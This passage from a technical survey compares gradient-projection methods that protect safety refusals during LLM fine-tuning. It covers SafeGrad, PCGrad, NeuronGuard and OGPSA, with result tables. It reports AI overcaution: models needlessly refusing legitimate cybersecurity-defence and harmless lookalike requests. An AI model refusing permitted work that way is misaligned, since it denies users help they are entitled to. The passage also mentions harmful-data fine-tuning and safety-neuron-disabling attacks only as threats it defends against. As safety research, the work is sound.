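Ma, Liu and colleagues ran the most careful comparison in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), and projecting after Adam did badly by comparison. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B to label the sentiment of texts with codes, then checked whether the model still gave the answers it had got right before training. The protected behaviour was ordinary instruction following, not refusal. All the projection methods used the same 48 stored examples and computed fresh gradients at each of the 128 steps.

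Some runs applied one pooled constraint, as A-GEM does, and others applied a separate constraint to each category of old behaviour, as GEM does. The table gives averages over eight runs. The first two numeric columns show the percentage of old answers preserved on 23 original prompts and on 120 additional prompts.

| Method | Original prompts | Further prompts | New task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
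| No protection | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| Pooled constraint, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| Pooled constraint, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| Separate constraints, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Separate constraints, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| Replay, adding 10% old examples | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

When a pooled constraint was applied after Adam, every step satisfied it within numerical tolerance, but the model still lost almost all the behaviour the constraint was meant to preserve. To explain how this can happen, Ma and colleagues split the change in the old loss into four parts, only one of which projection controls. The other three come from curvature within each step, an out-of-date gradient, and differences between the stored examples and the behaviour that matters. The gradients were fresh in this case, so the likely causes are curvature and unrepresentative examples.

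It is less clear why projecting before Adam worked so well, since the resulting steps need not satisfy the constraint. It may act partly as replay. The correction adds a multiple of the old-task gradient, and if this happens before Adam, the addition enters the optimiser's running average and keeps influencing later steps. A correction applied after Adam doesn't enter the average, so it changes only one step.

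None of these comparisons used a safety loss, so the best place to project for safety is still unknown. But they show that exact first-order protection is neither enough to preserve old behaviour nor always necessary.

### Projection with LoRA's two factors

LoRA adds another complication, because the model uses the product $BA$ and training changes both factors. If they start at $B_0$ and $A_0$ and change by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$, the product changes by

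$$B_0\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A_0 + \Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

If $B$ and $A$ are single numbers instead of matrices, and $B$ goes from 1 to 1.1 while $A$ goes from 2 to 2.1, their product rises by 0.31. This is the sum of the three terms, which are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01.

The conflict test also works with LoRA gradients. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (Tekmen, Yin and Tong, 2026) shows that LoRA gradients and full weight gradients give the same first-order effect of a small LoRA parameter change on an old loss. However, the smallest correction to $A$ and $B$ isn't generally the smallest correction to the weights the model uses, so LoRA projection may sacrifice more task progress than necessary.

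The test has to cover both factors. Wang, Su and Ma (2026), in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, studied what goes wrong if it covers only $A$. They trained Qwen3-8B to classify encyclopedia entries and then Amazon reviews, and tried to stop the second task from changing how the adapter responded to stored features from the first. Even a perfectly protected $A$ leaves the term $\Delta B\,A_0$ free to change that response. They measured the unwanted response as a percentage of the size of the whole weight change:

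- Projecting only the gradient of $A$ left 19.12%.
- Projecting the actual change in $A$ after the optimiser step left 16.44%.
- Freezing $B$ and projecting only the gradient of $A$ left 15.33%.
- Freezing $B$ and projecting the actual change in $A$ left 0.005%.

Task performance improved much less than these figures suggest. Over sequences of four tasks, the combined method cut the average accuracy loss on earlier tasks from 2.47 points to 0.86, but final average accuracy hardly changed (80.38% against 80.45%). On Mistral-7B, where forgetting was more severe, the same change cut the loss from 9.77 points to 1.13 and raised final accuracy from 75.0% to 81.7%.

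A rule that treats the entries of $A$ and $B$ as one long vector avoids the one-factor problem, because its inner product includes both $B_0\,\Delta A$ and $\Delta B\,A_0$. It omits only the product of the two changes, which is tiny for one step. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero too, so at the first step the test depends on $B$ alone.

### How SafeGrad works

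SafeGrad, the method that Yi and colleagues published in August 2025, applies the A-GEM rule to safety and adds two other ingredients. Each training step goes as follows:

1. SafeGrad draws a batch of the customer's data and computes the task gradient $g_t$.
2. It draws a batch of safety examples and computes the safety gradient $g_s$, using the KL loss as the safety loss.
3. If $\langle g_t, g_s\rangle$ is negative, it projects $g_t$ as above. Otherwise it leaves $g_t$ alone.
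4. It adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight $\rho$ (rho), and updates the model with $\tilde g + \rho\, g_s$. By default, $\rho$ is 1.

Yi and colleagues chose the KL loss because it carries more information than a written refusal. A refusal loss trains the model to produce one particular sequence of words, whereas the KL loss trains it to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, including those that would begin a harmful answer. But the KL loss's gradient starts at zero, so the first step has no safety gradient to project against.

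The last step goes beyond GEM by adding a term that lowers the safety loss, whereas projection alone is meant only to keep it from changing. After a projection, the first-order change in the safety loss is $-\eta\rho\|g_s\|^2$, which can't be positive. This holds for the plain gradient step in the published algorithm, but the experiments used AdamW. Yi and colleagues plot the cosine between the gradients after projection, and it is zero wherever they had conflicted, but the formula guarantees this. The plot doesn't show whether the AdamW step still conflicted with safety.

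### Main results

In the main experiments, the customer's dataset had 1,000 examples, 5% to 25% of them harmful, and SafeGrad used 100 safety examples. Yi and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters. The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B on film reviews, and the average covers five proportions of harmful examples.

| Method | Harmful score at 5% | Harmful score at 25% | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
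|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 32.84 | 94.08 |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| Secret trigger (BESA) | 5.0 | 22.5 | 15.16 | 93.58 |
| Safety prompt at use only (PTST) | 3.7 | 19.7 | 11.70 | 93.39 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 93.71 |

Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and penalizes moving the weights too far at each stage. BESA trains the model to behave safely when its input contains a secret trigger, which the provider then adds to users' prompts. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when people use the model.

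SafeGrad has no advantage over simply mixing in safety examples when 5% of the data is harmful. It gains an advantage as the harmful ratio rises, because the other defences weaken while its own performance hardly changes. On the other models, SafeGrad's average harmful scores were 2.92% for Llama-3-8B and 5.78% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.06% and 45.52% after undefended training. On school mathematics, Gemma's harmful score was 3.80%, and its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% without a defence. Accuracy may be higher because harmful examples interfere with learning mathematics, or because the KL loss stops the model from losing mathematical ability it already had.

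### How much does projection contribute?

SafeGrad differs from mixing in safety examples in at least three ways: it projects the task update, it uses a KL loss, and it gives the safety examples more weight. At a harmful ratio of 20%, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 11.7% with an ordinary refusal loss and 4.4% with the KL loss, a comparison that isolates the effect of the loss. The score was 54.1% with undefended training and 32.7% with safety examples mixed in.

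Projection may not account for all of the drop from 32.7% to 11.7%, because the two methods both train on written refusals but use different amounts of replay. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others for ten epochs shows the model each safety example ten times, or about 1,000 showings in all. SafeGrad draws a whole safety batch at each of 1,000 steps. If those batches hold ten examples, like the task batches, that makes 10,000 showings. SafeGrad also weights the safety gradient about ten times as heavily relative to the task gradient.

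The example with two weights shows why this matters. In each row, the step size is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 1.

| Update uses | Vector | Change in safety loss | Task progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient | (−3, 4) | +0.2 | 100% |
| Projected task gradient | (−2.2, 4.4) | 0 | 96.8% |
| Task gradient plus safety gradient | (−1, 5) | −0.3 | 92.0% |
| Projected task gradient plus safety gradient | (−0.2, 5.4) | −0.5 | 88.8% |

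Adding the safety gradient lowers the safety loss here even without projection. Projection only raises the weight on the safety gradient from 1 to 1.4. If the gradients had equal length and a cosine of −0.05, it would raise the weight only to 1.05, which seems too small a change to justify a separate method.

Projection matters more when the safety gradient is short. If the safety gradient in the example were (0.2, 0.1), adding it to the task gradient would no longer offset the damage, and the safety loss would rise by 0.015, whereas SafeGrad's step would still lower it by 0.005. Over a whole run, simple addition might therefore let the safety loss rise until the safety gradient is long enough to offset the task gradient's effect. With more harmful data, that effect is stronger, so the safety loss would level off at a higher value. SafeGrad's projection prevents this rise, at least to first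 order, which would explain why its results stay flat as the harmful ratio rises.

That argument is plausible, but Yi and colleagues did not test it by keeping the same KL loss and $\rho$ and switching off the projection. They also did not test projection with $\rho$ set to zero. They did vary $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, which lowered the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% at best and reduced task accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. The amount of added safety gradient therefore makes little difference within that range. Projection may account for most of the safety benefit, or even the smallest amount of KL replay may be enough.

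Ma and colleagues' projection methods had no added replay term, so their experiment offers some indirect evidence of how well projection works alone. With a pooled constraint before Adam, projection preserved 54.6% of answers on the further prompts, compared with 3.7% for unprotected training and 74.0% for replay. Projection therefore helped substantially, but replay did better and was simpler to run. Replay also protected the old answers better during training. On the original prompts, both methods finished at 97.8%, but after 16 of the 128 steps the projected model had fallen to 29.9% and the replay model only to 91.3%. If refusals behave the same way, a provider that stops training early could release a projected model when it is least safe.

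### Tests by other researchers

SafeGrad did much worse when Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *SPARD*. They fine-tuned models on school mathematics and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. They repeated the experiment with four harmful datasets, and the figures below are averages over the four.

| Model | Unsafe answers: original | Unsafe answers: no defence | Unsafe answers: SafeGrad | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: SafeGrad |
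|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 87.9 | 30.2 | 77.7 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 | 91.4 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 64.3 |

On Qwen, SafeGrad prevented most of the damage with little loss of accuracy. On Llama, most answers were unsafe and the model learned little mathematics. With one of the four harmful datasets, 98.4% of Llama's answers were unsafe, almost the same as with no defence. Lisa, which had done poorly in Yi and colleagues' tests, kept unsafe answers to 24.2% on the same model, with slightly higher accuracy than SafeGrad.

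Chen and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and their conditions were harsher. They used a learning rate five times that of Yi and colleagues and a stricter judge, which gave even the original models high scores. The first-order approximation is less accurate at a higher learning rate, which might explain some of the failure on Llama, but the same learning rate didn't cause a similar failure on Qwen. SafeGrad also worked reasonably well when Chen and colleagues trained all 1.7 billion weights of SmolLM2. Unsafe answers fell from 74.0% to 23.2%, and accuracy fell from 51.5% to 50.4%.

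Their own rule corrects the weights instead of the gradient. It first takes an ordinary task step and then measures the safety loss at the new weights, $\theta^+$. If this loss is above a threshold $\tau$ (tau), it moves the weights to

$$\theta^+ - \min\left(\frac{L_s(\theta^+) - \tau}{\|g_s\|^2},\ \eta_s\right) g_s,$$

where $g_s$ is now the safety gradient at $\theta^+$. The fraction is the smallest correction that would bring the loss back to the threshold if the loss were linear. The limit $\eta_s$ stops the correction from becoming too large. In the experiments it equalled the learning rate for the task.

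Chen and colleagues also choose safety examples that suit the task, which accounts for part of their success. Even with randomly chosen safety examples, their rule averaged 15.9% unsafe answers on Qwen, about half SafeGrad's 30.2%, probably because it responds to the current level of the safety loss. SafeGrad's conflict test depends only on the direction of the next step, so damage from curvature or from the optimiser doesn't trigger it. The safety gradient that SafeGrad adds may repair such damage, but its weight $\rho$ stays the same however high the loss has risen.

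### Computing cost

The projection requires little computation, only two inner products and one addition over the trainable parameters. On a 355-million-weight GPT-2 model with LoRA, Tekmen and colleagues measured about 0.2 milliseconds per A-GEM projection, compared with almost two seconds to solve GEM's optimisation problem. Most of the extra computation comes from calculating a second gradient at every step.

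Yi and colleagues measure resource use in gigabyte-hours, the memory used multiplied by the time taken. Ordinary fine-tuning for 1,000 steps used 7.32 gigabyte-hours. SafeGrad used 14.43 with a refusal loss, about twice as much, and 27.71 with the KL loss, almost four times as much. The KL loss uses more because it also requires the original model's word probabilities. Yi and colleagues recommend the refusal loss for developers with limited resources, although in their test it left almost three times as many unsafe answers as the KL loss.

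Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues found that SafeGrad took 54% longer than ordinary fine-tuning on the same graphics processor (390.5 minutes compared with 253). *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that projecting at every step "often" requires two to three times the computing resources of ordinary training, and calls this impractical for large models. It proposes selecting training examples with suitable gradients beforehand instead.

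Developers could reduce the extra computation and memory in simpler ways. Chen and colleagues' rule used one safety example per step and added only 8% to the training time. The KL loss doesn't need a second copy of the model when training uses LoRA, because switching off the adapter recovers the original. A developer with a fixed set of 100 safety examples could also compute the original model's probabilities once and store them.

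## Which objective gives way when gradients conflict

SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged, but the projection formula doesn't require that choice. Swapping the two gradients in the formula gives an equally valid rule that corrects the safety gradient instead. A rule can also correct both gradients or pick one at random to correct.

Making the task objective give way assumes that the safety examples correctly show what to refuse, and that the customer can do without whatever the projection removes. Letting either objective give way assumes that the two losses matter about equally. Making the safety objective give way assumes that the model must keep its existing abilities, and that developers should add safety only as far as they can without reducing those abilities.

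In practice, the order of training has mostly determined which objective gives way. SafeGrad starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests and teaches it a task. Methods that make safety give way start from a capable model and teach it to refuse. Both use projection to protect earlier learning from new training, as in continual learning.

*SPA* (2025) describes a stricter priority, lexicographic optimisation, in which harmlessness comes first and helpfulness only decides between equally harmless models. Taken literally, this would justify giving up any amount of helpfulness for the slightest gain in harmlessness. Projecting the task gradient is less strict because it doesn't sacrifice task progress to lower the safety loss.

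### What each choice does to one step

The earlier two-weight example, with $g_t = (-3, 4)$, $g_s = (2, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, shows how much the choice matters. Each rule in the table makes its correction and then adds the two gradients.

| Gradient corrected | Combined update | Change in safety loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−1, 5) | −0.300 | −2.300 |
| Task | (−0.2, 5.4) | −0.500 | −2.220 |
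| Safety | (−1.24, 5.32) | −0.284 | −2.500 |
| Both | (−0.44, 5.72) | −0.484 | −2.420 |

Correcting one gradient means adding a multiple of the other, so with only two gradients, choosing which one to correct amounts to choosing their weights. Correcting the task gradient $g_t$ adds $|\cos|\,\|g_t\|/\|g_s\|$ to the weight on the safety gradient $g_s$, while correcting the safety gradient adds $|\cos|\,\|g_s\|/\|g_t\|$ to the weight on the task gradient. The shorter gradient therefore gains more weight when the other is corrected. For example, when the task gradient is longer, correcting it might raise the safety weight to 1.4, while correcting the safety gradient would raise the task weight only to 1.08.

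The symmetric rule therefore doesn't treat the two objectives equally when their gradients differ in length. If the task gradient is ten times as long as a well-trained model's short refusal gradient and the cosine between them is −0.05, correcting both gradients gives safety a weight of 1.5 and the task a weight of 1.005. This is nearly the same as correcting only the task gradient.

### PCGrad corrects both gradients

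Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the best-known symmetric rule, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"). They designed it for networks that learn several tasks at once, where no task has a prior claim. Each step goes as follows:

1. PCGrad computes the gradient of every task on the current batch.
2. It takes one task's gradient and goes through the other tasks in random order. Whenever the gradient, as corrected so far, conflicts with another task's original gradient, PCGrad projects it.
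3. It does the same for every other task, adds up the corrected gradients and passes the sum to the optimiser.

With three or more tasks, the order of projections matters because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. PCGrad uses a random order so that no task always comes last. With only a task loss and a safety loss, each gradient can conflict with only one other, so there is no order to randomize. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on random order suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

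Yu and colleagues don't consider conflict harmful in itself, since following the summed gradient is the right way to lower the summed loss. They expect damage when three conditions coincide, a combination they call the "tragic triad": the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the summed loss curves sharply upwards along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and the curvature makes the step lower the dominant task's loss by less, and raise the other task's loss by more, than one would predict from the gradients alone.

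One of their theorems makes this precise for two tasks. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the gradients, $t$ the step size, $L$ an upper limit on the curvature of the summed loss, and $\ell \le L$ a lower limit on its curvature along the ordinary step. Two further quantities compare the gradients:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}, \qquad \xi = (1-\cos^2\phi)\,\frac{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|^2}.$$

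$\Phi$ is 1 when the gradients have equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. A PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary step does if

$$\cos\phi \le -\Phi, \qquad \ell \ge \xi L, \qquad t \ge \frac{2}{\ell - \xi L}.$$

These conditions are hard to meet at the cosines that researchers have measured for safety. Because $\ell$ can't exceed $L$, the conditions can hold at a cosine of −0.05 only if one gradient is about 80 times as long as the other, and at −0.16 only if it is about 25 times as long. PCGrad can also lower the summed loss more than an ordinary step when conflict is mild and steps are small, as in the table above. But its update there is about an eighth longer, and to first order, ordinary training could do at least as well with a higher learning rate.

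PCGrad did well in the settings it was built for. A single network trained with it on 20 image-classification tasks reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks for each task. It also learned all ten tasks in a simulated robot benchmark, while ordinary shared training learned fewer than half.

### Why PCGrad's guarantee does not rank safety first

The convergence theorem covers two convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a step size of at most $1/L$. Under these conditions, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. The proof shows that each step taken in conflict lowers the summed loss by at least

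$$\tfrac12\, t\,(1-\cos^2\phi)\,\|g_1+g_2\|^2.$$

This amount is positive until the summed gradient is zero or the gradients are exactly opposite. In the second case, each projection removes an entire gradient and training stops. Yu and colleagues think this is unlikely with noisy batches. For losses that aren't convex, such as those of language models, they prove only that training approaches a nearly flat point of the summed loss or stops because the gradients are exactly opposite. The convergence theorem and the tragic-triad theorem never apply to the same step, because the tragic-triad theorem requires a step size of at least $2/L$.

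The convergence theorem concerns only the sum of the losses, so the safety loss can rise while the sum falls. Suppose a model has one weight $x$, a task loss of $x^2/2$ and a safety loss of $(x-1.5)^2/2$. At $x = 2$ the gradients are 2 and 0.5, which have the same sign, so PCGrad leaves them unchanged. The largest step the theorem allows takes the weight to 0.75, where the summed loss is at its minimum. The sum falls from 2.125 to 0.563, but the safety loss more than doubles, from 0.125 to 0.281.

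SafeGrad with $\rho = 1$ would take the same step, since it too projects only when gradients conflict. With two losses, PCGrad protects safety for very small steps, because the inner product of its update and the safety gradient is $(1-\cos^2\phi)\|g_s\|^2$, which is never negative. But it has no rule for choosing among the many possible end points where neither loss can fall without raising the other.

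### NeuronGuard chooses at random

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) correct only one of two conflicting gradients, chosen at random. They argue that the random choice keeps the method from systematically favoring one objective, and that correcting only one gradient avoids shrinking the update unnecessarily. The argument about shrinking is doubtful when conflict is mild. In the two-weight example, correcting both gradients gives an update of length 5.74, while correcting one gives 5.40 or 5.46. For gradients of equal length, correcting both gives the shorter update only when the cosine between them is below about −0.78. On average, the NeuronGuard rule adds half as much extra weight to each gradient as PCGrad does.

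The method also has a different purpose from SafeGrad. The fine-tuning data is harmless, and the threat comes afterwards, from attackers who disguise harmful requests or switch off the neurons (individual units of the network) that refusals depend on. Gao and colleagues train a simple classifier on each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They treat the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in that classifier as safety-critical, and update the selection every 200 steps. The safety loss is the sum of three terms:

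- the negative log-probability of a fixed refusal to a harmful request
- the same quantity with the safety-critical neurons set to zero, which forces other neurons to learn to refuse
- the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without those neurons.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92% accuracy on film reviews with NeuronGuard and 93% without it. Five ways of disguising harmful requests succeeded at most 1% of the time with NeuronGuard, compared with 15% to 35% without a defence. NeuroStrike, an attack that switches off safety neurons, succeeded 4% of the time instead of 89%. NeuronGuard reduced accuracy more for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, from 65% to 58%.

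Gao and colleagues also varied the projection rule on Llama. All figures are percentages.

| Gradient corrected | Film-review accuracy | Success of disguised requests | Success of NeuroStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 | 10–15 | 80 |
| Both | 66 | 6–17 | 22 |
| One, at random | 92 | 0–1 | 4 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomly choosing which gradient to correct. It has no variant that always corrects the task gradient or always corrects the safety gradient, so the benefit may come from correcting only one of the two, regardless of which.

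The size of the gaps is also hard to explain. Removing the projection made the model worse at both refusing and the task, where 59% accuracy is not far above guessing between two labels. If the conflict had only favored one objective over the other, one of them should have improved. Training may have become unstable without projection, in which case the table is weak evidence about which objective gives way. With projection, accuracy changed only to 93% when the weight on the safety loss was halved and to 89% when it was doubled.

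### OGPSA makes safety yield

Safety training can make a model less capable, an effect called the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to reduce it by adjusting the safety gradient rather than the task gradient, the reverse of SafeGrad. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), removes from each safety gradient the part that lies along the gradients of general abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) had already adjusted safety gradients to protect general abilities in reinforcement learning.

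OGPSA represents general ability with two small reference sets, 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and computes a gradient on a batch from each. A procedure called Gram–Schmidt then turns these gradients into unit vectors at right angles to each other. It scales the first gradient to length 1, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and scales what remains, or discards it if almost nothing is left. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix $U$ and span the protected subspace. OGPSA replaces each safety gradient with

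$$\tilde g_s = g_s - U U^\top g_s$$

and rebuilds $U$ every few steps. Unlike SafeGrad and PCGrad, it doesn't check for conflict. It removes the component along the reference gradients even when that component would have improved general ability, so it forgoes progress that the two objectives could have shared.

Sun and colleagues prove that $-\tilde g_s$ is the best direction under this constraint. They call a direction feasible if it is at right angles to every reference gradient, so that a small step along it leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. Their steepest-feasible-descent proposition states that, among all feasible directions $v$ of length 1, the safety loss falls fastest along

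$$v^* = -\frac{\tilde g_s}{\|\tilde g_s\|}.$$

The proof splits $g_s$ into $\tilde g_s$ and a part inside the protected subspace. Any feasible $v$ is orthogonal to the second part, so $\langle g_s, v\rangle = \langle \tilde g_s, v\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this inner product is at least $-\|\tilde g_s\|$, and $v^*$ reaches that value.

The proposition requires $\tilde g_s$ to be non-zero. If the safety gradient lay entirely inside the protected subspace, no feasible step would lower the safety loss to first order, and safety training would stop. The proposition also applies only to small plain gradient steps and the chosen reference losses. It does not explain why safety should be the objective that gives way.

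### OGPSA's results and cost

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further safety training on 10,000 examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates refusals, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer refusals over harmful answers, first separately and then in sequence. On Qwen they also tested gradient projection memory (GPM), an older projection method from continual learning. The table shows Qwen's scores on five of the ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, where higher is always better.

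| Benchmark | Before | Plain training | GPM | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (WildChat) | 16.0 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Resisting disguised requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
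| Average gain over all ten | | 33.91 | 32.64 | 39.06 |

On Llama, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO in sequence, OGPSA kept more general ability than plain training but gave up some safety. It raised the instruction-following score from 43.3% to 57.7%, while refusals of harmful WildChat requests fell from 59.4% to 45.8%. This trade-off did not appear on Qwen with DPO alone, where OGPSA raised WildChat refusals from 41.4% to 49.4% and left instruction following almost unchanged.

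The average gain is a poor guide to this trade-off. It is the mean percentage change from the original model across ten different benchmarks, so those with low starting scores dominate it. On SimpleQA, plain training lowered Qwen's score from 3.33% correct to 0.79%, which counts as a 76% loss, while OGPSA's 3.61% counts as an 8% gain. That difference of under three percentage points accounts for more than OGPSA's whole lead. Without SimpleQA, the order reverses, and plain training averages 46.2, GPM 43.8 and OGPSA 42.5. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

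Another of their tests casts doubt on the explanation. They replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems and repeated the supervised fine-tuning on Qwen. The SimpleQA score still recovered, to 3.44%, and WildChat refusals rose to 66.2%, higher than with plain training. By the paper's formula, the average gain is about 43.6, higher than with the intended reference sets. If mathematics problems protect factual recall this well, the protected directions may be less specific to particular abilities than the method assumes.

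Plain supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and fine-tuning with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA processed 11% more text than plain fine-tuning but took 61% longer, so most of the extra time was probably spent handling gradients.

### When a legitimate task resembles a harmful one

Which objective has priority matters most when a customer's legitimate data overlaps with the requests refused in the safety examples. A company might fine-tune a model for network defense on explanations of how malware survives a restart, while the safety examples include refusals to write malware.

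Models already struggle with this distinction. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a contest in which students defend computer systems. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Refusals were more common when a request said the work was authorised (21.8%) than when it did not (11.6%).

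Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, help to explain why the gradients would conflict in such a case. They measured how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's output on another, which depends on how much the gradients overlap. Harmful prompts overlapped heavily with harmless ones that merely sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the overlap stayed high throughout safety training. Training models to refuse 1,000 harmful prompts raised their refusal rates on the harmless lookalikes to above 20%. By the same reasoning, training a model to answer the lookalikes should weaken its refusals of harmful requests, so the company's data would conflict with safety even though none of it is harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly attributes needless refusals to harmless cues that models pick up from harmful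 training prompts.

The more strongly the gradients conflict, the more progress the yielding objective loses. At a cosine of −0.3, projection keeps 91% of that objective's first-order progress, but at −0.9 only 19%. If the task yields under strong conflict, the model may learn the company's terminology and file formats but still refuse questions about malware. If safety yields, with defensive questions as the reference set, the model keeps answering those questions, but safety training does little to stop it answering an attacker's version of them. Projecting both gradients, or one chosen at random, divides the loss between the objectives but doesn't help the model distinguish defensive prompts from an attacker's.

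Letting the safety objective give way looks more dangerous in medicine. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless medical exam questions lowered refusal rates on harmful requests to between 62% and 67%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made three model families less safe but one safer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) warns that specialised training can also make unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, so each failure to refuse may do more harm.

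Existing tests can't show which priority handles such cases best. SafeGrad's main tasks, film reviews and school mathematics, contain little that safety examples would teach a model to refuse, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often their models refuse needlessly. Sun and colleagues use only the harmful prompts from XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect needless refusals. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all four of their safety tests.

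A provider that trains on strangers' data has good reason to put safety ahead of the task, because it can't easily check what the model will learn from that data. It can limit the harm to task performance by changing the safety examples. If they include borderline but legitimate requests paired with helpful answers, the safety gradient no longer pushes the model to refuse those requests, so it conflicts less with a legitimate task. Lu and colleagues instead train the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them before safety training begins, and report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety.

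*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the choice of projection rule matters less for safety once training includes borderline requests. Orthogonal projection scored 0.95 on one safety test, and PCGrad scored 0.96. Halving the weight on harmful examples reduced needless refusals on most tests but lowered the safety score from 0.96 to 0.86.

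## Protecting several directions at once

A single averaged safety gradient, like SafeGrad's, can hide damage to particular kinds of refusal. Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradient of its refusal loss is (1, 0, 0) on weapons requests and (0, 1, 0) on fraud requests. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A task gradient of (−2, 2, 1) has an inner product of zero with this average, so a method that checks only the average detects no conflict. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step still raises the loss on weapons requests by 0.2 and lowers the loss on fraud requests by the same amount.

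Drawing a new safety batch at every step helps a little, since some batches will contain mostly weapons requests. But if ten kinds of request had gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, protecting their average would protect only one of the ten dimensions they span.

How much safety gradients differ in practice is an empirical question. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a separate constraint for each category of old behaviour preserved more of that behaviour than one pooled constraint did, but none of the categories was refusal. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, cite research that found that one dominant direction in a model's internal states captures refusal, while other directions at right angles to it encode additional safety features.

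### Removing a whole subspace

To protect $k$ directions at once, one can build an orthonormal basis for them ($k$ vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other), put these in the columns of a matrix $U$ and project as OGPSA does:

$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g).$$

The product $U^\top g$ contains the inner product of $g$ with each of the $k$ protected directions, and multiplying it by $U$ gives the part of $g$ that lies in the protected subspace. Since $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix, $U^\top \tilde g = U^\top g - U^\top g = 0$, so $\tilde g$ is orthogonal to every vector in the subspace, including the gradients used to build it.

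The columns have to be orthogonal for this to work. In the example above, suppose a developer wanted to protect (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and projected them out one after the other. The first projection turns (−2, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1), and the second turns that into (−1, 1, 1), which conflicts with (1, 0, 0) again. With an orthonormal basis for the same subspace, the result is (0, 0, 1).

The brackets in the formula mean that $U^\top g$ is computed first, which avoids building the matrix $UU^\top$. For a model with 8 billion weights and ten protected directions, that matrix would have 64 billion billion entries. Computing $U^\top g$ first takes about 160 billion multiplications in all, a small fraction of the computation needed for the gradient itself.

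Projection keeps a fraction $1 - \|U^\top g\|^2/\|g\|^2$ of the first-order task progress. Protecting a few randomly chosen directions would remove almost none of it, because a random $k$-dimensional subspace contains on average only $k/d$ of the squared length of a gradient with $d$ entries. Projection removes much more when the task gradient lies mostly in the protected subspace, as in the three-weight example, where only a ninth of the progress remains.

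### Orthogonal gradient descent

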